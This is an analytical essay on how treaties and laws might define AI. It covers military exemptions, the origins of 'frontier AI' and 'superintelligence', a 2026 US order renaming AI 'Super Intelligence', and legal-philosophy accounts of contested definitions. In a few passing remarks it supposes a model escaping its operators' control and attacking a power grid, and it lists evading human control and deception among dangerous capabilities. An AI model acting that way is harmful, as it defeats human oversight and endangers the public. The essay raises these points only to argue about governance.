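The Council of Europe's convention on AI excludes national defence entirely. Its parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

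Two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, adopted in March and July 2024, covered only non-military uses. China led the July resolution, which was about helping poorer countries build up their AI abilities. That December the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI, which affirmed that international law applies and asked governments for their views but set no detailed limits.

These texts regulate peaceful work on AI and exempt military work, whereas the chemical convention permits peaceful work and bans the use of poison in war. Governments can defend the exemption by arguing that the laws of war already apply to their armies and that a consumer-protection office shouldn't inspect secret weapons. That argument is reasonable for a targeting system but less convincing for a general-purpose model that could help design a pathogen, because the model would be as dangerous in a ministry as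 in a company.

### Systems A and E

The table applies these approaches to the two identical models. The first two rows cover a hypothetical AI treaty that reuses the wording of an older treaty.

| Approach | A, a company's public service | E, the defence ministry's copy |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose criterion | Allowed for peaceful uses | Depends on what the ministry intends |
| Tlatelolco, on the American reading | Covered if its abilities suit warfare | Covered for the same reason |
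| EU AI Act | Covered | Excluded while its use is exclusively military or for national security |
| Council of Europe convention | Covered | Excluded as national defence |
| Ban on a particular act | Applies to anyone who uses A for the act | Applies equally, unless armed forces are exempt |

The EU's exclusion matters less for E if A's developer sells A in Europe, because the developer must then test A for systemic risks. Most of the results will also apply to E, which has the same weights. The exclusion would matter much more if the ministry removed E's safeguards, trained it further, or ordered a model that no civilian ever used, because the Act would not require anyone to test the military's version.

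Under the general purpose criterion, E's status would depend on evidence that the ministry controls. The ministry could use E to schedule deliveries and to plan an attack on a power grid on the same day. An inspector would need the records of what people asked E to do, and a defence ministry is unlikely to show those to a rival.

### Possession and conduct

The EU found it difficult to regulate general-purpose AI by purpose. The first draft of its AI Act, in 2021, mainly assigned duties according to a system's intended use, such as screening job applicants. A model that can screen applicants, write poetry and find flaws in software doesn't fit that scheme, and legislators later added separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act also defines "intended purpose" by what the provider specifies, including in its instructions and sales material, so the term wouldn't cover a model's ability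 to help make nerve gas, because no developer will advertise that use.

The chemical convention's check on types and quantities would also be much weaker for AI. Anyone holding ten tonnes of nerve agent has to explain why, but a second copy of a model costs almost nothing to make and might only be a backup. Inspectors would learn little from the type of model when the same one can serve a hospital and an army. They might learn more from what its holder had added, such as extra training on dangerous pathogens or a connection to weapons. Purpose could therefore define some specialised systems, much as the convention covers munitions "specifically designed" to release poison, even if it can't define the general model they are built on.

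One reply is that governments can prohibit conduct even where they can't prohibit possession. Most countries let people own kitchen knives and punish stabbings. Similarly, a treaty could ban using any AI model to make a biological weapon or to attack a hospital's computers, and it wouldn't have to define frontier AI. The ban would cover System A, the small distilled System B and the open-weight System D. It would also cover System E if the parties resisted adding a military exemption. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reportedly reached an understanding of this kind, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, although according to VOA no written statement from their talks included it.

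The history of chemical and biological weapons shows the risk of restricting conduct alone. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of these weapons in war. Many countries reserved the right to retaliate in kind and kept large stockpiles to do so. The later conventions banned development and possession because a state with a full arsenal can quickly decide to use it. Someone who holds a dangerous AI model can change its use even faster, since this only requires typing a new instruction.

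A ban on conduct also works mainly by threatening punishment, so it does little about accidents. If a model escapes its operators' control and attacks a power grid without instructions, there may be no human intention to prohibit. A law could still punish recklessness, such as giving a poorly tested model access to the grid's controls. But a court would then have to decide which models need testing and how much, which would require some measure of what the models can do.

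## The dispute over the words "frontier" and "superintelligence"

A legal definition can give a label almost any meaning. In 2022 a California appeals court ruled that bumblebees could count as fish under the state's endangered species law, which doesn't mention insects, because the wildlife code defines "fish" to include invertebrates. The drafters of an AI treaty could likewise call the systems they restrict "frontier AI", "superintelligence" or "Class 1 models" without changing which systems the treaty covers.

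The choice of label matters more when a text does not define it, because readers then rely on the word's ordinary meaning. It also matters because a government may refuse to sign a text containing a word that seems to concede an argument, even if it could accept the rule. Both problems arose in 2026, when the United States government began calling all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", a term other people already used for machines they wanted to ban.

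### How "frontier" came to mean danger

Shortly before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technologies at University College London, complained that the British government had let the AI industry set the agenda. He added that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich then searched news and academic databases for its origin. *Frontier AI* (Nerlich, 2023) reports uses of the phrase from about 2018, often in Chinese sources.

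In March 2018, for example, China Daily reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, had promised to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later, the American magazine CIO wrote that China was leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". Two articles by Chinese researchers followed in 2019, one on medicine and one on finance. The finance article counted expert systems among the frontier technologies, although these programs, which follow rules written by people, became popular in the 1980s. "Frontier" was a loose term of praise and didn't imply that the technology was dangerous.

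Nerlich's search, which she acknowledges was small, shows that OpenAI didn't invent the term, though the company may still have made it popular.

The safety meaning dates from July 2023, when Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, published a paper on regulating frontier AI. In the definition that Nerlich quotes, the term covers "highly capable foundation models" whose abilities might put the public at serious risk, regardless of how the models rank against their rivals. Four days later, Anderljung and two colleagues gave examples of such abilities, including designing chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation on a large scale and evading human control.

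Three weeks after Anderljung and his colleagues published their paper, four AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum and defined frontier models by comparison with the best existing ones. In September 2023 the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and described frontier AI in almost the same words as the paper. By the time of the summit it had switched to a comparison like the Forum's, defining frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

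System D, the leading system two years ago, could still meet the July definition but no longer meets the summit's. Two officials could therefore agree that a treaty should cover "frontier AI" without noticing that they disagree about whether that includes System D.

### Helfrich's objections to "frontier"

Gina Helfrich, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argued in a 2024 article, *The harms of terminology*, that people should stop using the term "frontier AI". One of her objections is to the word's history. In the United States, the frontier was the edge of European settlement, and settlers treated the land beyond it as empty although Native peoples lived there. She thinks the word makes AI development sound like heroic exploration, when companies are taking data and cheap labour from people who had little say.

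Like Gebru, Bender and their colleagues, she also worries that talk of future dangers distracts from present harm. Stilgoe made a similar complaint. He called the risks on the summit's agenda "mostly imaginary" and held a separate event that included discussions of policing, workers' rights and the climate.

The historical objection is weaker outside English. The usual Chinese word in this context, 前沿, means the leading edge of a field or a forward position in a battle, and has no connection with the American West. The Indian government put "Frontier AI" in the title of its 2026 commitments, although an objection based on colonialism might be expected to matter in a former colony.

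Helfrich's concern about attention is harder to answer. A legislature that passes a law about frontier models can still pass another about hiring software, and the EU's AI Act covers both. But a two-day summit can cover only a few subjects, and one about frontier AI will spend most of its time on the largest companies' newest products.

The case for keeping "frontier" is mostly practical. Three American states have written "frontier model" into their laws, and more than two dozen governments, including China's, accepted "frontier" at Bletchley. The word also suggests a boundary that moves, which suits a definition by comparison. Economists use it in this sense without alluding to the American West, and a "production frontier" is the most a producer can make from given inputs. The G7's phrase, "the most advanced AI systems", has fewer historical associations but is no more precise.

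The word "frontier" is also flattering, which discourages companies from denying that it applies to them. A company that tells a regulator its models are not at the frontier has to admit the same thing to its investors. A label such as "hazardous model" would give every developer a reason to argue that its models didn't belong in the category.

### The order of 29 September

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that American official documents would call AI "super intelligence". The Hong Kong news service etnet's *【ＡＩ】美國將「人工智能」改稱「超級智能」，中國外交部：尊重有關提法* reports that he hoped other countries would adopt the term. He objected to "artificial" because it "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

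A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, which Hindustan Times printed in full, directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies don't have to change older regulations, contracts or presidential actions, so the term "covered frontier model" remains in Trump's June order on cyber risks.

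Hindustan Times says the purpose is to improve the technology's public image. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of people wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

*What's In A Name* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the order places no duties on companies and contains no penalties. But the order declares that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms, so the firm advises companies to think about their wording when they write to agencies and to keep the original terms when they cite a statute or contract. Trump went further on 8 October, posting that the White House considered anyone who still used "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

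So far, the order has changed only the label, because it defines "Super Intelligence" the same way an existing federal statute defines "artificial intelligence". Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives that definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Lawmakers worded the definition to cover the whole field of AI.

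The order's reasons for the new name apply to far fewer systems than its definition covers. Its opening section praises "today's frontier systems" for amplifying human ingenuity across science and medicine, but the definition applies the new name to every AI system.

On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises about internal controls and outside audits. According to Arnold & Porter, its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it recommends its measures to every company "training and deploying frontier models". Because "Super Intelligence" now meant all AI, the accord used "frontier" to identify the smaller group of companies it was about.

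### The missing definition and the SEC mandate

The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send the president a proposed legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities praised in the order's opening section. The proposal must assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, and suggest changes to other statutes to match.

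The deadline was 28 November. By the end of that month, apparently no one had reported that Kratsios had delivered the proposal. He may have delivered it privately, since Arnold & Porter note that the order does not require the proposal to be published.

A definition that reflects the most impressive systems would exclude most of what agencies now have to call SI. A tax office with a simple fraud detector would then need another name for it, and the order discourages calling it AI. If Congress also replaced the old definition with the narrower one, some laws would cover fewer systems. Wiley Rein's lawyers list the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and authorisations for federal research among the laws that could need adapting. Keeping the broad definition would avoid this, but "super" would have no meaning if simple systems also counted as SI.

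On the day of the deadline, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would "soon be making that term mandatory". Shamik reports in *'Accuracy in language'* that Trump was annoyed with a Fox News presenter who kept saying "artificial". The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had already adopted the new term by 10 November, when *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards* (Bulusu, 2026) covered his remarks on super intelligence and financial data.

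The SEC could pressure listed companies in several ways, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). It could define "super intelligence" and treat similar terms as misleading, or have its staff question companies that use the old words in their filings. A binding rule would probably require a formal process, including a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave details, and no proposed rule or guidance seems to have followed by the end of November.

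Such a rule could also conflict with the SEC's work. In 2024 the agency penalised two investment advisers for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. A mandate based on the current definition would require a bank with an ordinary fraud detector to tell its shareholders that it uses "super intelligence", a term more likely to mislead them than "AI".

### Two accounts of one agreement

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed to official talks on AI before the new name existed. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced the talks in May, after Trump's visit to Beijing. The previous official talks took place in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

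Xi visited Washington in September, the week of Trump's UN speech. Late on 25 September the White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, released a list of eight agreed points, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The table compares the Chinese text with the American one, using the quotations and summary of the American text in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

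| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话 (China-US artificial intelligence dialogue) |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For 人工智能事件 (AI incidents) |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Yes, by both leaders | Not among the eight points |

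The two descriptions of the talks and the channel are nearly identical apart from the name. The contradiction is in the last row. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government's published results never use it.

On 26 September, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the US use of "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The spokesperson replied that China attaches importance to the American position and respects the American wording ("重视美方的立场，也尊重美方的提法"), according to *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (赵, 2026), a report for Chinese state television. The spokesperson added that the technology was still developing and that all parties could exchange views and "seek consensus", according to the English version in Global Times, *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*.

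The answer is polite and commits China to nothing. China can respect the wording without adopting it, and seeking a consensus implies that the governments haven't reached one. Trump had written that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China neither confirmed nor denied this. Two days later another foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

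Trump's reason for the change also works poorly in Chinese, because the 人工 in the Chinese phrase for AI means "man-made" and doesn't suggest a fake. Chinese officials would give up an established term to fix a problem that exists only in English.

### The older meaning of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that title. He defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess.

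Bostrom described three forms superintelligence might take. A machine might think as people do but much faster, it might think better than any person, or a large number of lesser minds might together outperform every existing human organisation. A law that tests one model at a time could miss the third form, since a thousand copies of one model working together might qualify even if a single copy didn't.

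In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

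"All humans" could mean that the machine beats the best individual at each task, or that it beats everyone working together. A machine could prove theorems better than any living mathematician and still accomplish less than the whole profession. The ambiguity hardly matters in a petition, but a prosecutor would have to know which meaning applied in a law.

On 23 September 2026, the day after Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence. Roll Call describes the banned technology as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. The "or" makes this definition much broader than Bostrom's. System C, the biological design model, falls far short of a human in most subjects, but someone might argue that the ban covers it because a pathogen it designed could kill everyone.

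The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Unlike superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, quite ordinary systems can have these characteristics. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players partly by bluffing, a form of deception. Without safeguards, Anthropic's Mythos 5 might already qualify because it could help with weapons.

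Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he presumably doesn't intend to ban poker programs. But if an enacted version were no more specific than these descriptions, it would ban some models that companies have already built. The list would also have far more practical effect than the definition of superintelligence, because officials can already test whether a model helps with weapons, while there is no agreed test for whether one exceeds human cognition.

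### A spam filter and a banned machine

A simple spam filter learns from emails that people have already sorted. Suppose the word "prize" appears in 5 percent of the junk messages and 0.1 percent of the ordinary ones, and that half of all messages are junk. The chance that a new message containing the word is junk is then

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.001) ≈ 98 percent,

so the filter moves it to the junk folder. To learn from 100,000 emails of 200 words each, the program has to count 20 million words, which might take 10⁸ operations. The American threshold for a frontier model, at 10²⁶, is a billion billion times higher.

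Under the September order, this spam filter counts as "Super Intelligence" because people set its objective, it predicts which messages are junk, and its decisions change what appears in an inbox, which is a virtual environment. Sanders and Casar use the same term for the technology they want to ban.

The space in "super intelligence" is unlikely to distinguish it from "superintelligence". The two sound the same, and Global Times wrote the American term as one word. In Chinese, both terms are written the same way. The foreign ministry was asked about 超级智能, which is also the Chinese title of Bostrom's book.

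| System | "Super Intelligence" in the September order | "Frontier AI" in the July 2023 paper | Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense | Sanders-Casar ban, as Roll Call describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | No | No | No |
| A, the leading model | Yes | Yes, if it could be dangerous enough | Not merely for leading the benchmarks | Possibly, through the list of precursors |
| B, distilled from A | Yes | Yes, if it could be dangerous enough | No, if A isn't | Possibly, for the same reason |
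| C, biological design | Yes | No, because it isn't a foundation model | No, because it is too narrow | Possibly, as it could help design a weapon |
| D, the leader of two years ago | Yes | Yes, if it could be dangerous enough | No, if A isn't | Possibly, through the list of precursors |
| E, the military copy of A | Yes | Same as A | Same as A | Possibly, unless the law exempts the military |

The order's definition produces the same result in every row, so a government can't use it to decide which systems need special rules. It could also complicate negotiations under the Sanders-Casar bill, which would require a new federal AI department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligent AI. Under the order's definition, an American proposal to "ban super intelligence" would cover spam filters, so the diplomat making it would first have to explain that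 the term didn't have its official meaning.

### A channel without a shared name

The September agreement shows that the United States and China, though rivals, can set up talks and a communication channel while using different names for the subject. They have managed larger differences before. In the English text of their 1979 communiqué establishing diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges" China's position that Taiwan is part of China, while the Chinese text uses 承认, a verb that usually means "recognise". The two countries have maintained relations for decades without resolving the difference.

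In 1979, however, each side knew what the other meant. The AI texts are less clear, since the name is in dispute and neither government seems to have published a definition. If "SI incidents" is used as in the September order, a spam filter that deletes an important email could cause one. If it is used in Bostrom's sense, there may be nothing to report until somebody builds a superintelligence. Officials presumably mean something between these extremes. According to Yeni Safak, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has suggested that the talks could address AI agents that no one can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. But it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

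A hotline can work without a definition of when to use it. The 1963 agreement set up a link between Washington and Moscow for use "in time of emergency" but did not define that phrase. Either side could send a message whenever it thought one was needed, and staying silent did not break the agreement. The new channel may work in the same way. It is therefore weak evidence that the two governments could agree on which AI systems to restrict, because neither has yet accepted a restriction that depends on defining those systems.

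## Whether any definition can be neutral

A hotline can work without a definition, but a treaty that restricts some AI systems has to specify which ones. Each government will want to know whether the definition favors its rivals, and "neutral" can mean several things in that discussion.

### Four senses of neutral

Suppose a treaty restricts every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether this definition is neutral depends on the sense of the word.

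| Sense | Question | Is 10²⁶ FLOP neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Does the definition avoid praise and blame? | Yes |
| Application | Do parties with opposed aims get the same answer from the same facts? | Mostly, if they agree on what to count |
| Selection | Did the drafters choose the criterion without a view of what matters? | No |
| Burden | Does the definition cost every party the same? | No |

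People who call a compute threshold objective are usually referring to how it is worded and applied, while those who call it biased are usually referring to how it was chosen or whom it burdens, so both can be right. A treaty most needs its definition to be applied neutrally, because the parties could then use it without first settling their dispute.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers call concepts such as cruelty and courage "thick" because they combine description with evaluation. "Bad" is thin because it expresses disapproval of an act but barely describes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to Bernard Williams, who wrote in 1985 that applying a thick concept is both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". For example, whether a man is selfish depends on how he treats other people, and calling him selfish gives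 them a reason to object.

"Catastrophic" fits this description well, because an event has to do great damage to count as catastrophic and the word implies that people should try to prevent it. "Frontier" fits poorly. The word is flattering, but praise isn't part of its meaning. It places a model near the top of a ranking, and people can use it whether they think such models are wonderful, dangerous or dull.

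A thick word can still have a neutral legal use. Philippa Foot argued that facts alone can justify some evaluations. She thought it would be inconsistent to accept that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect but deny that it is rude. A common reply is that people who see nothing wrong with overt sexual display can agree that a dance is one without condemning it. They might call it "lewd" only in inverted commas. Similarly, a company lawyer can report a "catastrophic risk" as California's SB 53 defines it while privately thinking that the law's figures are too low.

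This works for the harms that legislators have already listed. John McDowell argued that an outsider who didn't understand a community's values couldn't predict how its members would apply a thick concept to new cases. Philosophers still dispute the argument, but legislators face a similar difficulty with new kinds of harm. An AI system might, for example, corrupt a country's land registry so badly that nobody could prove who owns a house, without hurting anyone or damaging any houses. To decide whether to add this to the list, legislators would have to ask what made the other harms catastrophic.

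### Persuasive definitions

A definition can also favor one side without containing any word of praise. Charles Stevenson explained how in his 1938 essay "Persuasive Definitions", later included in *Facts and Values*. A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keeps its emotional force, with the conscious or unconscious purpose of redirecting people's interests.

Stevenson imagined a community in which "cultured" meant widely read and familiar with the arts, and the word had become high praise. One member cared more about imaginative sensitivity, so he insisted that this was the "true meaning" of culture. Anyone who accepted his definition would start to admire sensitivity more and reading less, although he had offered no evidence that it was better.

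Ravindran and colleagues do something similar with "frontier" in their proposal for frugal AI in India. They write that the frontier need not be the largest model, and that "it can also be the smallest or right-sized model that does the job". The word keeps its prestige, but that prestige now goes to engineers who get the most from each watt and rupee rather than to laboratories with enormous data centres. The new meaning would suit India, where, in their view, access to computing power is the main constraint. That doesn't make it wrong, and Stevenson himself warned that pointing out persuasion does not necessarily mean condemning it.

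Most legal definitions of "frontier model" are not persuasive in Stevenson's sense. He excluded definitions that people give mainly to classify things, as long as they don't suggest that no other classification is legitimate. A statute that sets a compute threshold for its own purposes probably meets that condition.

"Catastrophic risk" is a harder case because "catastrophic" has much more emotional force. Stevenson, quoted in *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, a page from the French national research agency CNRS, wrote that a persuasive definition usually makes a word more precise "within the boundaries of its customary vagueness". California's definition does this, and it leaves out mass unemployment. A voter who hears that the state has dealt with catastrophic risk may worry less about jobs, whether or not legislators intended this.

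The American order did the reverse when it renamed AI "Super Intelligence" but kept the old definition. Stevenson quotes a closer parallel from the linguist Leonard Bloomfield, who noticed that builders were advertising empty houses as "homes".

### Essentially contested concepts

People may never agree about words like these. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that disputes about some concepts, including art and democracy, are endless but can still be reasonable.

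W. B. Gallie imagined a sport with no scores, referees or seasons, in which the team that plays best is the champion. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. Each team's supporters sincerely think that it plays best, and they try to convert the others. No general principle can settle which team is best, because the supporters disagree about what good play is. An argument can still have force, just as a fine display of fast bowling may convert a wavering supporter of another team and make that team's loyal fans take notice.

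Gallie set seven conditions for a concept of this kind. The table applies them to "frontier" and "catastrophic".

| Condition | "Frontier" | "Catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|
| It credits someone with a valued achievement | Roughly, since leading a field is an achievement | No, because it condemns |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as skill in programming and biology | The harm does, such as deaths and lost property |
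| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes |
| What counts can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict | Yes | To some extent |
| Each side knows that others use different criteria, and defends its own | Sometimes | Yes |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | No | No |
| Competition between the uses plausibly helps to develop the achievement | Doubtful | No |

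The last two conditions separate contested concepts from confused ones. When a concept is confused, people use one word for different things and could stop arguing if they noticed. Gallie thought democracy met the condition of a shared example because many rival movements claim to follow the French Revolution.

The term "frontier" seems confused, because some people use it for models with dangerous capabilities and others for models close to the best. A treaty could give these two groups separate names, and the parties would then only have to decide which group to regulate. They could also agree on a benchmark and a date to settle which models were at the frontier, much as a sports league's champions keep their title for a year even if another team has become better.

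"Catastrophic" fails Gallie's test because a catastrophe isn't an achievement. Gallie defends endless argument over a concept on the grounds that it can improve the thing being argued about, as people who compete over the true meaning of democracy may improve democracy. That defence doesn't apply to catastrophe, which nobody is trying to improve. Governments still disagree deeply about the word because they weigh deaths, lost jobs and lost rights differently, and a clearer definition won't change those priorities.

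### Vehicles in the park

Parties who agree on a definition may still disagree about how to apply it. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy electric car. Hart called this uncertainty in general words "open texture".

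H.L.A. Hart gave two connected reasons why legal rules leave some cases unsettled. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't imagine. A lawmaker who bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet matters more than letting cars in, but hasn't yet decided whether it also matters more than letting children play with toy cars.

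"Frontier" and "catastrophic" both have open texture, as nearly all general words do. System A is a plain case of a frontier model. The distilled System B is a doubtful case, like the toy car, because it has nearly all of A's abilities but used very little compute. A compute threshold removes some of the doubt, but people can still disagree about which operations count as training. A casualty threshold doesn't settle whether two attacks a month apart are one incident.

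Lawmakers can fix a term's meaning regardless of the consequences, but Hart warned that they then settle future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". For example, a strict threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP excludes System B before anyone has asked whether it is dangerous.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected that Hart made interpretation depend too much on the meaning of single words. He asked whether the rule against vehicles in the park would stop local patriots from mounting a working army truck there as a war memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, but the rule's purpose may not apply to a monument. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Fuller as insisting that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself.

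Rival governments seem able to apply a numerical definition the same way without agreeing on its purpose, although Fuller's view implies that they could not. Two inspectors can see that 5 × 10²⁶ is more than 10²⁶ without agreeing on why the limit was set. But they would need to consider its purpose in unclear cases, and rivals are most likely to quarrel over those.

Within a country, a court or an agency can make the choice. Hart's example is an agency that sets a "fair rate" for an industry. No rate is uniquely correct, so the agency has to find a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. If the parties to a treaty have no such body, each will make the compromise for itself.

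### The argument against neutrality

The general case against neutral definitions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A binding definition assigns burdens.
2. Any measurable criterion assigns them unevenly.
3. Choosing a criterion requires a judgement about which dangers matter.
4. Therefore, no binding definition is neutral.

A binding definition nearly always assigns burdens, though only in combination with the duties attached to it. The main exception is a definition used to ban something nobody wants, such as an autonomous weapon that its own army can't switch off. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* notes that statutory definitions can give people rights as well as obligations. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, helps determine which employees can safely report a danger.

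The claim about uneven burdens is also true, partly because "even" can mean equal amounts or equal shares of revenue. If every covered company has to buy a $1 million audit, it costs 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $10 million. A fee proportional to revenue would equalise the percentages but make the amounts unequal. No rule can equalise both unless the companies have the same revenue.

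However, the parties can keep an uneven definition and compensate for it elsewhere in the agreement. If a threshold costs one state $3 billion a year more than it costs its rival, the rival could pay that state $1.5 billion a year to equalize their costs. Compensation is much harder when the definition makes a state lose military advantage, because the states may not agree on what that advantage is worth.

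Choosing a criterion requires a judgement about what matters. Even if drafters chose one at random, somebody would have to select the options. Drafters who copy an existing law, as New York copied California's, adopt the judgement behind it. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* cites a finding by Krafft and others that AI researchers more often define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance. Krafft and others suggest that the policymakers' definitions might direct attention towards future threats.

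A technical definition can conceal a value judgement. Stevenson discussed the proposal that a "just" wage is the one workers would get in a perfectly competitive market. He observed that this definition, though it seems detached, would please people who were thriving under existing conditions more than people who weren't. Defining frontier AI in FLOP also seems detached but suits some parties better than others.

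Still, the parties don't have to agree on everything that counts as catastrophic. Suppose one government counts mass deaths and attacks on power grids, while another counts attacks on power grids and mass unemployment. They can agree to restrict models that can attack a power grid, and tests can show which models those are. But no test can settle whether to restrict a model that only causes mass unemployment, because the two governments may agree about everything the model does and still disagree about whether that is catastrophic.

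The conclusion therefore follows for only two of the four senses of neutrality. The premises show that a binding definition can't be neutral in its selection and is very unlikely to be neutral in its burden, but not that its wording must express praise or blame, or that opponents must get different results when they apply it.

### Speed limits and drink-driving

Traffic laws can be applied neutrally even though writing them involves trade-offs. Legislators choose a speed limit for a purpose and must weigh deaths against longer journeys, but a racing enthusiast and a road-safety campaigner will read the same number from a speed camera.

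The same is true of drink-driving limits. In 2014 Scotland lowered its limit from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, while England kept its limit at 80. A driver with 65 milligrams was then over the limit in Scotland but under it in England. A brewer and a temperance campaigner might disagree about which law was better, but they would agree on how each applied to this driver. Similarly, governments could disagree about why powerful AI is dangerous and still apply a compute threshold in the same way.

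The analogy with traffic rules is weaker when the threshold determines who may compete. Hart observed that it doesn't matter which side of the road the law chooses, as long as everybody knows which it is. Drivers have no lasting reason to dispute such a rule, since they all gain from having one. A speed limit burdens some drivers more than others, but rival delivery companies must all obey it, so it rarely determines which of them stays in business. But a limit on AI training could determine which state has the better cyber weapons.

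A state also has more control over the measurement than a driver. The driver doesn't own the breathalyser, and a court can overrule his interpretation of the law, whereas a state might estimate its own training compute, interpret the treaty for itself and threaten to leave. Suppose the treaty sets a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP and uses the EU's 30 percent allowance for error. A state that had used 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP could report 8.4 × 10²⁶ and appear to comply. Its rival might estimate the same run at 1.5 × 10²⁷ and accuse it of cheating, though both estimates would be within the allowance.

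The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 offers some evidence on both sides. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships each, and Japan 315,000. The treaty excluded fuel from a ship's tonnage, which suited navies that had to cross oceans, yet this definition remained in use for more than a decade. Japan's main complaint was that its allowance was too small, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave. It also built cruisers heavier than it declared under a later naval treaty.

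### A leader and a follower

The same conflict would arise over a fixed ceiling on training compute. Suppose the leading state's largest training run so far used 10²⁷ FLOP and the second-place state's used 10²⁶. Without a limit, each would quadruple its training compute every year, in line with Heim and Koessler's estimate of recent growth. Suppose a treaty then bans any new run above 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

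| Years after the treaty | Leader's largest run (FLOP) | Follower's largest run (FLOP) | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 10 times |
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 times |
| 2 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.25 times |
| 3 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ | None |

If C is the compute of a state's largest run and K is the ceiling, the state reaches the ceiling after

t = log(K ÷ C) ÷ log 4 years.

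The leader reaches the ceiling in six months and the follower in about 26. For the 20 months in between, the ceiling restrains only the leader. Without the treaty, the leader would have kept its tenfold advantage and reached 6.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP after three years.

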